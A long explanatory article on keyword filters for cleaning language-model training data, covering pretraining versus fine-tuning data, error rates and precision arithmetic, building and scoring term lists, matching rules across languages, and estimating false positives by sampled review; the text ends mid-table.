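# Keyword Filters for AI Training Data: False Positives, Missed Content and Human Review

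## What keyword filters do to training data, and how their errors are counted

A keyword filter flags text that contains a listed word or phrase. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these filters to find unsafe material in the text a model learns from, so they can delete, rewrite or check it before training. Engineers often call the list a blocklist. Chinese technical standards, which require one, call it a keyword library.

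A keyword filter matches letters without regard to meaning, so it makes two kinds of error. It flags safe text that contains a listed word, and it misses unsafe text that contains none. How much harm each error does depends a good deal on the kind of training data.

### Pretraining data and fine-tuning data

Language models learn in two main stages, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes. In pretraining, the model practises predicting the next word across a very large body of text, and picks up language and facts by doing so. The largest Llama 3 model was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as people prefer. Much of this stage is fine-tuning on examples that usually pair a prompt with a good response, from which the model learns to produce similar responses.

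Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so each example influences the model more than a single web page does in pretraining. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used about 18 million fine-tuning examples, and *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) used 100,000 for a Chinese legal model.

"Unsafe" also means different things in pretraining and fine-tuning. An unsafe pretraining example is a document with harmful content, such as a pornographic page, a hateful forum thread or instructions for making a weapon. An unsafe fine-tuning example is one whose response the developer would not want the model to give. The prompt alone does not determine whether the example is unsafe, because a harmful request can have a good response.

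The developer first collects examples from the web, public datasets, paid writers or, very often now, other models. Software removes broken and duplicate examples. The keyword filter then compares the text of each remaining example with every entry on its list and records a hit when one matches. Deleting an example that gets a hit takes the least work, but a more careful developer sends it to a classifier, a trained model that scores the whole text for a category such as "unsafe", and passes doubtful cases to a human reviewer, who can keep, rewrite or remove the example. In this kind of pipeline, an example without a hit skips the later checks and goes straight into training, so nobody catches a miss unless the developer also looks at text that the filter did not flag.

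### Why fine-tuning data is the harder case

Suppose the keyword list contains the word "poison", and a prompt asks how to poison a neighbour's dog. One training example pairs that prompt with a substance and a dose, while another pairs it with a refusal and advice on talking to the neighbour about the barking. The filter flags both because both contain the prompt, even though the developer wants the model to learn the refusal. It also flags an example in which a frightened owner asks what to do about a dog that has eaten rat poison.

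Developers put such refusals into the data on purpose. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA gathered unsafe prompts from public datasets, including prompts that use common jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training), and paired them with refusals. Prompts about self-harm got responses that point to suicide prevention helplines. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), software assigns each prompt a type of response, such as a helpline, a refusal with a short explanation, or an answer to only the harmless part of the request. By *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the collection had grown to about 135,000 examples in seven languages. A keyword filter aimed at harmful requests would flag a large part of this material, and a filter with a better list would flag more of it. NVIDIA checked the English responses with a content-safety classifier instead.

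One fix is to search only the response. This helps, but the filter can still flag safe responses and miss harmful ones. A refusal often names the thing it refuses, and a message about a suicide helpline is likely to contain the word "suicide". The examples in *Nemotron 3 Super* also include a reasoning trace, which is written-out thinking before the answer that explains why the request may be unsafe. This trace is very likely to contain the listed words. The harmful answer about the dog, however, might name a product and a quantity without using the word "poison".

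The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes prompts that a word list could almost never sort correctly. OpenAI had models rewrite requests for disallowed content into "boundary prompts", which resemble the originals as closely as possible but ask for nothing disallowed. A grading model then checked that GPT-4 did not refuse them. This was meant to teach GPT-4 to distinguish disallowed requests from allowed ones with similar wording.

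Some developers also search for the wording of refusals. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes removing fine-tuning examples that contain refusal patterns or unhelpful responses. Meta took a milder approach with Llama 3, adjusting the proportion of examples that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" after finding them too often in its data. Either step makes sense for making a model less evasive. But a developer who runs both a refusal filter and a harm filter over the same dataset can remove the safety examples, because the refusal filter matches their responses and the harm filter matches their prompts.

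### The case for a word list

The main advantage of keyword filters is that they need little computation or human time. An ordinary computer can search 200,000 short texts for several thousand phrases in minutes. A classifier has to run a neural network over each text, and a person who spent one minute on each would need more than 3,300 hours.

Given the same text and matching rule, a word list also produces the same hits every time, on any machine. *Toxicity of the Commons*, a 2024 paper on cleaning open datasets, sorts toxicity filters for pretraining data into those based on web addresses, word lists and classifiers, and points out that the classifiers have often been proprietary products whose results outsiders cannot reproduce. It also cites evidence that one of them, the Perspective API, is more accurate than rule-based methods. A developer may therefore have to give up some accuracy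 to use a filter whose mistakes others can trace.

Errors are easy to trace with a keyword list because each hit comes with the word that caused it. A reviewer who sees a bad deletion knows which entry to change, and an outsider can object to a single entry without understanding the rest of the system. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published scripts for the rule-based filtering of its fine-tuning data along with *Olmo 3* (2025). Many companies disclose far less. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) has a category called "blackbox filtering" for developers who rely on internal policies or outside services and do not reveal their criteria.

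None of this makes a list correct. Anyone can read a public list, and a poor one can still travel a long way.

### The best-known public list

Shutterstock, which licenses stock images, originally created *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* to keep offensive terms out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Users had attached billions of keywords to its images. Staff chose words for the list by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They put the list online, invited additions and admitted that the choice of words was subjective.

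Whether a word should be suggested to a stranger is a sensible test for a search box, but a much less sensible one for a training dataset, because a word that fails it may belong in a medical article or a court judgment. Programmers nevertheless used the list for many purposes, from filtering profanity on websites to screening poll entries.

The word list came into use in AI through C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They discarded every page that contained any word on the list. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reported that this step cut the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million, and they also examined what it removed. Google's T5 and Switch Transformer, among the largest English language models of their day,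 were trained on C4.

The developers of the Falcon models decided against matching a word list to the text of web pages, partly to avoid losing legal and medical content, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). Instead, they identified adult pages by web address alone, using a ban list of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address, where an innocent mention is less likely than in the text.

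Shutterstock's list is no longer maintained, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that merges it with other public lists. The merged collection has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and its compilers ask native speakers to review it. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators of independent social networks, includes the Shutterstock list in a directory of such resources. It suggests software could use the lists to restrict content or flag it for human review, and it urges caution when using them in any language.

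### Who uses keyword filters now

Older reports from the large companies confirm that they used keyword methods on pretraining data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta counted "dirty words" on web pages to find adult sites that its lists of banned domains had missed. For GPT-4, OpenAI combined a lexicon with its own classifiers to find and remove inappropriate erotic text. A year later, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that OpenAI filtered data with safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a service that scores text for harmful content. It added that pretraining filters alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

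The most direct recent example for fine-tuning data is the Chinese legal model described in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*. Its developers built a "sensitive word dictionary" and used it to remove responses that might contain harmful information. Legal material made up 30% of their examples. Such a dictionary is hard to apply to law, because an accurate answer about a criminal charge has to name the crime.

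Other developers use the same technique on fine-tuning data for different purposes. NVIDIA found that some of the models it used to generate training examples occasionally produced text that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it searched for phrases such as "our values" and patterns beginning "our nation" or "our party", and deleted every example that matched. This filter could also delete harmless examples, such as a small company's mission statement that contains "our values".

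In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA applied fixed rules to recordings of models repairing software. Some of the rules detect particular commands, such as those that fetch code from a remote source, and debugging statements left in the finished work. The Allen Institute's filters for *Olmo 3* remove examples that mention a model's date cutoff, because these could lead the new model to make false claims about itself. Keyword filters suit these problems well because the fault is in the wording itself rather than in a dangerous subject.

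Other recent reports describe methods that assess the whole text for harmful content. NVIDIA runs its safety data through a classifier. The South Korean company Naver has a language model score examples without reasoning traces for helpfulness and safety, and discards those with low scores, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). These reports don't show that keyword filters for harmful content have become rare in fine-tuning, since companies choose what to publish and could easily leave out a word list.

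Researchers still run large keyword filters on pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied whether removing dangerous knowledge makes open models safer. Its blocklist alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, and its keyword list flagged 9.30% of pretraining data. Its researchers chose to catch nearly all relevant text and accept many false positives, an approach they call probably unsuitable for production training.

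### Counting the errors

An invented dataset shows how to measure such a trade. It holds 200,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 2,000 are unsafe and 198,000 are safe. The share of unsafe examples, the prevalence, is therefore 1%. A keyword filter goes over the whole set and gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Safe | 9,900 | 188,100 | 198,000 |
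| Total | 11,700 | 188,300 | 200,000 |

The 9,900 safe examples that the filter flags are false positives. The 200 unsafe examples that it does not flag are false negatives. Three rates follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of unsafe examples that the filter flags: 1,800 / 2,000 = 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe examples that the filter flags: 9,900 / 198,000 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of hits that are in fact unsafe: 1,800 / 11,700 = 15.4%.

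The false positive rate, which is the share of safe examples that a filter flags, is easy to confuse with precision, the share of flagged examples that are unsafe. The filter in the table flags 90% of unsafe examples and only 5% of safe ones, yet 11 of every 13 hits are mistakes because the dataset has 99 safe examples for each unsafe one. If the developer deletes every hit, the unsafe share of the dataset falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and the developer loses 5.5 safe examples for each unsafe one removed.

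Overall accuracy, the share of examples the filter sorts correctly, would hide all this. It is 95% here, but a filter with an empty keyword list would flag nothing and score 99%.

The link between the rates is a short formula:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With recall at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, precision would be 66.7% at a prevalence of 10% and 1.8% at a prevalence of 0.1%. The keyword list is the same in both cases, so precision on one dataset is a poor guide to precision on another unless one knows how much unsafe material each contains. For half of the hits to be correct at the original 1% prevalence, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.9%, which would reduce the number of wrong hits from 9,900 to 1,800.

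The formula assumes a fixed false positive rate, which is optimistic for fine-tuning data. The 5% is an average over all the safe examples. The rate may be close to zero for recipes and grammar exercises but close to the filter's recall for refusals of harmful requests, because the prompts that were refused contain the same words as the unsafe examples. Adding more safety training data will therefore raise the false positive rate, even if the keyword list stays the same.

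The percentages that researchers publish most readily, such as the 9.30% and 8.42% above, are the share of all documents that the filter flagged, whether rightly or wrongly. This share is 5.85% in the invented dataset, and it is different from all of these rates. If the prevalence is known, the share flagged limits how high precision can be. With 2,000 unsafe examples and 11,700 hits, precision could not exceed 17.1% even if the filter had caught every unsafe example. The share flagged sets no such limit on recall, since all 11,700 hits could in principle be safe.

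## Writing the keyword list and the matching rule

Before writing a keyword list, a developer needs a written definition of unsafe text to judge whether each hit is correct. For the invented dataset of 200,000 fine-tuning examples, the definition might read: "A response is unsafe if it gives practical help with injuring a person or an animal, or if it encourages self-harm. Refusals, first aid and factual discussion are safe." By this definition, hits on the refusal to help poison a neighbour's dog and on a rude joke are both false positives. The hit on the joke would be correct if the developer added swearing to the definition.

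In *What Are They Filtering Out*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers filter harmful content out of pretraining data. They found that recent reports tend to describe the filtering in very general terms. Google, for instance, wrote in its report on the Gemma models that the filtering was meant to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances".

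A ready-made list implies a definition of what to filter, even if nobody wrote it down. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, includes two public word lists. The Shutterstock list covers sexual vocabulary, and the other, a version of the hate speech database Hatebase, mainly covers racial and misogynist terms. Neither would be much use for the definition above, since a response can explain how to injure someone in polite language.

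### Where the terms come from

Subject experts can write terms from their own knowledge. They know slang that may not appear in a small sample of documents, and they can tell when a word also has an innocent meaning. But they forget some terms, and a small group cannot easily produce thousands.

Statistical ranking starts from documents that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. A program counts how often each word occurs in the two groups and puts the words most typical of the harmful group at the top. This can turn up words that no expert would have thought of, but also words that rank high only because of how someone collected or wrote the documents.

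In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. They then counted words that appeared in only one request of a pair. "Never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one. "Own" appeared only in the harmless request in 14,815 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmful one, presumably because a harmless request often concerns the writer's own account or property. A ranking based on these pairs could put "never" high on a list of dangerous words.

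A language model can also extract terms from harmful documents. *Deep Ignorance* did this for pretraining data, using 15,231 scientific papers with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It prompted Llama 3.3 70B to list scientific keywords that were unlikely to appear in general text, then to confirm that each keyword was relevant to biological risk on its own. This is much faster than asking experts, but the final list of 6,178 terms still included "bioinformatics", the name of an entire field. Extracting terms only from harmful papers doesn't directly measure how often harmless papers use them.

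### Scoring a term

A simple score shows how often a term appears in harmless documents as well:

score = harmful documents with the term / all documents with the term

A term that appears in 40 harmful and 60 harmless documents scores 40 / 100 = 0.4. The score is the precision that a filter would have on the labelled documents if its list contained only that term. The developer chooses a cut-off and drops every term that scores below it.

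*Deep Ignorance* used a cut-off of 0.4, which the researchers chose by testing different values on a separate set of labelled documents. The appendix gives two slightly inconsistent descriptions of the score, but it explains the result as a list in which harmful papers account for at least 40% of each term's occurrences.

What a score of 0.4 means depends on how many harmful and harmless documents the developer started with. Suppose the term appears in 40 harmful documents and 60 harmless ones. If the developer started with 1,000 of each, the term appears in 4% of the harmful documents and 6% of the harmless ones, so it is more typical of harmless text. If the documents come from the invented dataset, with its 2,000 unsafe and 198,000 safe examples, the term appears in 2% of the unsafe examples and only 0.03% of the safe ones, so it is a very good sign that an example is unsafe.

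The labelled papers in *Deep Ignorance* included 24,453 harmful ones and 66,360 on general biology. With roughly those proportions, a term equally common in both groups would score about 0.27. A term at the 0.4 cut-off would be less than twice as common in the harmful papers as in the general biology papers.

The odds ratio avoids this dependence on the mix:

odds ratio = (harmful with the term / harmful without it) / (harmless with the term / harmless without it)

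An odds ratio of 1 means that the term is equally common in both groups. For the term above, it is 0.65 with 1,000 documents of each kind and about 67 in the invented dataset. The odds ratio is therefore better for ranking terms, and the share is better for predicting how many hits will be wrong. But the share predicts this well only if unsafe documents are as prevalent in the labelled sample as in the dataset. If a term appears in 4% of unsafe documents and 6% of safe ones, it will flag 80 unsafe and 11,880 safe documents in the invented dataset. Its precision there is 0.7%, compared with 40% on the balanced sample.

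Both measures can overrate rare terms. A term that appears in one harmful document and no harmless ones scores a perfect 1.0, and its odds ratio is infinite. A common remedy is to add 1 to each of the four counts in the odds ratio. With 1,000 documents of each kind, the rare term then gets an odds ratio of about 2, while a term found in 40 harmful documents and no harmless ones gets about 43. The developer can also ignore terms that appear in fewer than, say, five documents.

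Moving the cut-off trades precision against recall. Suppose the developer scores terms on a balanced sample of safe and unsafe examples, makes three lists with different cut-offs, and runs each over the invented dataset:

| Lowest score allowed | Unsafe examples flagged | Safe examples flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 1,400 | 1,980 | 70% | 41.4% |
| 0.7 | 1,800 | 9,900 | 90% | 15.4% |
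| 0.5 | 1,900 | 29,700 | 95% | 6.0% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 400 more unsafe examples but also flags 7,920 more safe ones, or about 20 for each extra unsafe example caught. Lowering it further to 0.5 flags another 198 safe examples for each extra unsafe one. A developer who deletes every hit might reasonably stop at 0.9, but one who checks hits first can use a lower cut-off if they have enough time and computing power to check them all.

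Wrong hits also add up across a list. A term that flags one safe example in 10,000 looks harmless on its own, but a thousand such terms could together flag up to 10% of the safe data. The developer therefore has to test the whole list as well as each term.

### A hand-written list and its test documents

*Alignment Pretraining* used a handwritten keyword list to remove two kinds of text from pretraining data: general discussion of AI, and stories or essays in which an intelligent non-human entity behaves badly. The list began with terms that tend to appear in these texts, such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator".

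The finished list has 685 terms in nine categories. Any one of 221 terms is enough to flag a document. These include fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, AI companies, AI safety organisations, and technical terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". The other 464 terms flag a document only when a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", appears with a term from another category, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

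Combining terms lets the list include a word like "dangerous", which would match too many documents on its own. But the two words can be anywhere in the document. An article about a robot vacuum cleaner would match if it warned, ten paragraphs later, that a damaged battery is dangerous. The list of negative nouns includes "goals", so a report on a robot football game would match too. The instant term "transformer" can also refer to a piece of electrical equipment.

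To test the list, the researchers labelled 529 documents. Of these, 230 were about misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) or about conflict between humans and other intelligent beings. The researchers aimed for a list that would flag all 230 but less than 10% of the training data. The finished list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, a later stage that uses higher-quality text.

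Meeting the target of 100% recall is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers used the same 230 documents to design the list. When a draft list misses a test document, its author can add a word from that document to catch it. With enough additions, any list can reach 100% on the documents its author has read, but the added words may not catch similar documents elsewhere.

Suppose the developer reads 200 of the 2,000 unsafe examples in the invented dataset and adds terms until the list catches all 200. If the list then catches 1,600 of the other 1,800, recall is 100% on the examples the developer read, 88.9% on the rest, and 90% overall. A developer who looked only at the first figure would not know that 200 unsafe examples were still in the data.

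The choice of documents can also make a list look more effective than it is. The researchers found many of their 529 documents by looking for web pages with science fiction terms, and took others from LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, and from a collection of AI safety literature. Such documents are likely to use the vocabulary that an AI safety researcher would put on a list. A short story about a household machine that quietly deceives its owner, written without technical terms, is less likely to be among them.

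The usual remedy is to set some labelled documents aside and leave them unread until the list is finished. *Deep Ignorance* divided its labelled documents into three sets, for building, adjusting and testing the filters. The researchers had also rewritten some papers, and they kept every version of a paper in the same set. Fine-tuning data needs the same care, because developers often generate many versions of one prompt. If one version is used to build the list and another to test it, the test is too easy.

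None of this undermines the list's main purpose in *Alignment Pretraining*, which was to produce a dataset with very little writing about AI. That didn't require a precise filter. The paper suggests that later work could use classifiers to filter more precisely.

### Ranking 20,000 keywords

*EGS* (Fei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a keyword list built using statistics and expert judgment. The Educational Guardrail System (EGS) protects school students who use a language model, and its keyword list screens their questions before the model answers. The steps that produced the list would also work for a training data filter.

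The researchers began with about 20,000 harmful keywords, including altered spellings that people use to get round filters. Matching all of them would have caused too many false positives, so they ranked the keywords by odds ratio, adding 1 to the counts as described above. They then tried the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% as the list of severe terms. The top 5%, or about 1,000 keywords, had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

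Experts then reviewed these terms, removing unreliable ones and adding dangerous expressions that the ranking had missed, based partly on experience with the system in real use. The final list had 350 terms. The system uses the remaining keywords only after a classifier has assessed the context.

The review was necessary because a high odds ratio does not make a phrase safe to block. "Commit crimes", "hate speech" and "having sex" can all score highly, but a student might ask about the legal consequences for teenagers who commit crimes, or the difference between free speech and hate speech. The ranking can identify phrases that are more common in harmful questions than in harmless ones, but someone has to decide whether blocking the harmless ones is acceptable.

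The students' questions have no answers attached. A developer who wanted to use the 350 terms on fine-tuning data would therefore need to score the terms again on labelled fine-tuning examples, including many refusals among the safe examples.

The F1 score may also be the wrong guide for choosing the size of a keyword list for training data. It gives precision and recall equal weight, but few developers value them equally. If a classifier checks every hit, a developer may prefer the top 10% or 20% of keywords, because the classifier can correct false positives but can't recover documents that the keywords miss.

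### Whole words and parts of words

A keyword filter also needs a matching rule, which determines what counts as an occurrence of a term. The simplest rule matches the term's letters anywhere in the text, including inside longer words. If the list contains "kill", this rule flags "She has the skills to run a hospital."

Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. IFTAS gives the example of "assistance", which a badly designed filter can turn into "\*\*\*istance". The problem also occurs in Japanese, where the word for yellow, *ierō*, contains *ero*, meaning "erotic".

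Short terms produce the most false matches when a filter looks for them inside longer words. The list in *Alignment Pretraining* includes "ai" as one of its words for an intelligent entity. If the filter had matched those two letters anywhere, it would have counted "said" as such a word and flagged every document that contained both "said" and "dangerous".

Whole-word matching avoids matches inside longer words by requiring a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the text on each side of the term. "Skills" no longer matches "kill", and "assistance" is no longer flagged. But it cannot help when the word itself has an innocent meaning. The safe questions in *EGS* include one about how to "kill" all "zombie child processes", which are leftover programs on a computer, and another about how "Killer T cells" find infected cells in the body.

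A keyword filter also cannot distinguish an insult from a report of one. IFTAS contrasts a sentence that calls someone a slur with "I was walking down the street and someone called me a Slur". A training example where a person describes such an experience and gets a kind response is well worth keeping.

### Word forms and spellings

Whole-word matching also misses some harmful text. A filter with only "kill" on its list correctly ignores "He was killing time" and "She killed the engine", but it does not match "killing him quietly" either. To catch other forms of the word, the developer has to add each one separately.

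*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) studies how ordinary-looking fine-tuning data can make a model behave in unexpected ways, and its keyword lists show how easily people forget a form of a word. The researchers used lists of forbidden words to keep the behaviour under study out of their datasets, and three of their four methods matched these as whole words, ignoring capital letters. The self-harm list has 38 entries, including "cut", "cuts" and "cutting", and "self-harm", "self harm" and "selfharm". But it has "wrist" without "wrists" and "knife" without "knives", so a response that mentioned only the plurals would pass a whole-word match.

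Some entries on the same list are redundant under whole-word matching. Any text containing "cut myself" or "razor blade" already matches "cut" or "razor". Such entries are harmless, but they make a list look more thorough than it is.

Software can handle word forms automatically. One method, stemming, cuts the endings off words so that "poisoned" and "poisoning" both become "poison". This saves work but can merge unrelated words. A widely used stemming program reduces "organization" to "organ", so a list meant to catch organ trafficking could flag every mention of an organization. Writing out the forms takes longer but is easier to check. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* does this for banned words such as "hack", "scam" and "steal".

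People who want to avoid a filter also misspell words on purpose. "P0ison" with a zero does not match "poison", and neither does "p o i s o n". The developer can convert common substitutions back into letters before matching, but must do this on a copy of the text, or the training data will change. Converting every zero to the letter "o", for example, would ruin arithmetic exercises.

Some filters accept wildcards, symbols that stand for any characters. Wildcards catch more spellings of a listed word but also match more harmless text. A user called ppcole gave an example on the support forum for Discourse, which is discussion-board software. The site's word list contained "f\*ck", and the filter matched "Federal-black" because the asterisk could stand for any run of characters. A safer pattern would let the asterisk replace only one or two characters.

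### Languages without spaces

Whole-word matching relies on spaces, which many languages use differently or not at all. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a filter that matches characters directly can match a term that spans two unrelated words. In 女性交流 ("exchange among women"), the last character of 女性 ("women") and the first character of 交流 ("exchange") form 性交 ("sexual intercourse").

The developer can use a tokenizer, a program that divides text into words or smaller units, to split the phrase correctly into "women" and "exchange". But a tokenizer may also split a listed term into pieces, none of which matches the list. Vietnamese has a similar problem because it puts spaces between syllables. *Ma túy*, meaning "narcotics", is one word, but a program that splits at spaces will separate it into *ma*, which can mean "ghost" on its own, and *túy*.

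Filtering code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, handles Vietnamese and Chinese by joining neighbouring units before comparing them with the list. It can join Vietnamese syllables with a space and Chinese units without one. This recovers terms that the tokenizer split, but it can also bring back the false match in 女性交流 if the tokenizer splits the phrase into single characters. A developer needs test sentences in every language the filter covers, written by someone who reads that language.

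### How many hits should count

A filter can flag a text after one keyword match or require several. In *Deep Ignorance*, a pretraining document had to contain at least two listed terms to be flagged, so one passing use of a technical term was not enough.

OpenDCAI's *BlocklistFilter* (2025), part of a data-cleaning tool, has a list of 403 English words and by default allows one of them per text. In its documentation, a sentence about the anal glands of frogs passes because it contains only one listed word, while an abusive sentence with three swear words does not.

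That result depends on how the program splits the text. The example uses a tokenizer, which separates words from punctuation, but by default the filter splits only at spaces. Two of the three swear words in the abusive sentence come directly before a comma or an exclamation mark, and with the punctuation still attached they would probably not match. The sentence would then have only one hit and pass.

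Allowing one hit is risky for fine-tuning data because many responses are short. A two-line response with one slur or one instruction to use a poison would pass. Long responses can fail the filter even when they are safe. Suppose safe text contains a listed word once in every 1,000 words on average, scattered at random. A safe response of 100 words then has about a 10% chance of at least one hit and a 0.5% chance of two or more. For a response of 2,000 words, the chances are about 86% and 59%. Real hits tend to cluster because a text that uses a word once often uses it again, so the developer should decide whether five uses of "poison" count as one hit or five.

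Dividing the number of hits by the length of the text can also treat long and short texts more equally. The documentation for ModelScope's *data_juicer.ops.filter*, part of a toolkit for preparing training data, describes a filter that keeps a text only if listed words make up less than a set share of it (4.5% by default).

This can also go badly wrong with fine-tuning data. If a 20-word message giving a suicide helpline uses the word "suicide" once, listed words make up 5% of the message and the filter removes it. A 1,000-word guide to making a weapon could contain 40 listed words and stay, because they make up only 4% of the text. A limit on the share of listed words suits profanity, since a text full of swearing is worse than one with a single swear word, but it suits dangerous instructions poorly because one sentence can do the harm.

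The developer can require a different number of matches for different terms. As in *Alignment Pretraining*, a specific phrase can be enough on its own, while a common word must appear with a second term. Requiring the two terms to appear in the same sentence or within ten words of each other would remove many of the accidental matches that come from searching a whole document.

### Prompt, response or both

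A fine-tuning example has at least two parts, a prompt and a response, and the developer has to choose which to search. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* describes one method that checked only the responses and another that removed an example if either its prompt or its response contained a forbidden word. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* applied its dictionary to responses.

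A keyword filter may need to search more than the final response. NVIDIA's audits for *Nemotron 3 Nano* found nationalistic narratives in reasoning traces as well as in final responses, so searching only the responses could have missed some of them. Similarly, a conversation may contain an unsafe response early on and end with a polite goodbye, in which case searching only the last turn would miss the unsafe response.

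Knowing whether a keyword appears in the prompt or the response can be useful, but it isn't enough to tell whether an example is safe. If "poison" is on the list and a user asks for help to poison a neighbour's dog, a short refusal and a harmful answer that both avoid the word give the same result, with a hit in the prompt and none in the response.

A sensible compromise is to search every part and record where each hit occurred. The developer can then, for example, send hits in responses to a strict check and hits that occur only in prompts to a quicker one. Alibaba Cloud's *LLM-Sensitive Keywords Filter (MaxCompute)*, a commercial tool for cleaning training data, supports part of this. Users choose which columns of a dataset to scan, and the tool can save the matched words beside each example. By default, it removes every example with a hit, so a developer who wants to review the examples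 first has to change that setting.

### Keeping the list in order

A keyword list needs regular updates because new slang appears and people reclaim words that were once only insults. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their system may struggle with new harmful expressions. Chinese standards prescribe a minimum size for a keyword library and weekly updates.

The record of each training dataset should include the version number of the keyword list that filtered it. Otherwise, a developer who finds a gap in a model's knowledge six months later cannot tell whether a term on the list caused it. The record should also include the matching rule, since the same words give different hits under a different rule. The hits are also worth saving permanently, since a tool may store them only for a limited time. Alibaba Cloud's tool, for example, keeps its temporary output tables for 28 days by default.

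Every term also needs a written reason, because without one a later employee may be afraid to remove a strange term. For "poison", the developer might write that the term is there to find responses that help someone injure a person or an animal, that it matches whole words in four forms, and that it often flags first-aid advice. The entry should also include the date and the name of the person who added it. Many tools have no place for such notes. The custom list for Alibaba Cloud's tool, for example, is a plain file with one keyword on each line, so the developer has to keep the notes in a separate document.

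The developer should test a new term before adding it. One useful test uses two permanent sets of sentences, those the filter must flag and those it must leave alone. The second set should include "She has the skills to run a hospital" and the question about killer T cells. A program can run the filter on both sets after every change to the keyword list and report any new mistake.

Such a test catches only the mistakes that someone has thought of, so the developer should also run the new term over real data. Discourse, for example, has a built-in test for listed words, but according to ppcole it did not find the "Federal-black" match.

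On real data, the developer should look mainly at the examples that only the new term flags. Suppose someone proposes adding "dose" to the list for the invented dataset. It matches 3,000 examples, 500 of which existing terms already flag. A person reads 100 of the other 2,500 and finds one unsafe example. At that rate, the term would flag roughly 25 more unsafe examples and 2,475 more safe ones, though an estimate based on a single find is very uncertain. Recall would rise from 90% to about 91%, while precision would fall from 15.4% to 12.9%. The developer might do better to reject "dose" alone and try it in combination with "lethal" or "undetectable".

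## Measuring false positives

A developer can estimate a filter's precision by reading a random sample of its hits. In the invented dataset, the filter flags 11,700 of the 200,000 fine-tuning examples. Only 1,800 of those hits are unsafe, but in practice nobody would know that at first. A program picks 400 hits at random, and people read each prompt and response in full and label the example safe or unsafe by the written definition. If they find 62 unsafe examples, the estimated precision is 62 / 400 = 15.5%.

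Another 400 hits would give a slightly different answer, so the estimate needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a common choice for percentages:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of sampled hits that are unsafe, n is the number of hits in the sample, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 62 unsafe hits out of 400, the interval runs from 12.3% to 19.4%. Across all 11,700 hits, that implies about 9,430 to 10,260 false positives. A sample of 100 hits with 15 unsafe examples would give a wider interval, from 9% to 23%. The developer would have to label about 1,250 hits to get an estimate within two percentage points either way.

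The sample has to be random because the first 400 hits in a file may all come from one source, and the hits people remember are usually the strange ones. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) is careful about this in its study of a different kind of filter. That filter removes post-training examples that resemble questions in a benchmark (a standard test), since a model that has seen the questions would score too well. Reviewers checked 59 items removed at one setting and found that 52 did not need removing. The paper does not treat this 88% as the error rate for all removals, although the figure strongly suggests that the setting is too loose.

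Fine-tuning data often contains multiple versions of one prompt. If 400 sampled hits come from only 100 original prompts, they hold less information than 400 unrelated hits, and the Wilson interval will be too narrow. One remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* uses to measure agreement between filters on sentences from the same web pages. For fine-tuning data, a program would draw original prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and recompute the precision from all the sampled hits from those prompts. It would do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

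Reviewers should also record why each hit is wrong. For *BENI Global 10* (2026), a collection of economic news in several languages, researchers compared a keyword filter with human labels on 200 random articles per language. The filter's precision was 89%, and most of the false positives were metaphors, such as "inflation of rhetoric" in political commentary. In fine-tuning data, false positives might come from refusals, first aid, fiction and computer jargon.

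### Errors by term

Suppose the developer sorts the hits in the invented dataset by the term that caused them. For simplicity, each hit here matches only one term:

| Term | Hits | Unsafe | Safe | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| kill | 4,200 | 210 | 3,990 | 5% |
| drug | 2,600 | 130 | 2,470 | 5% |
| shoot | 1,500 | 60 | 1,440 | 4% |
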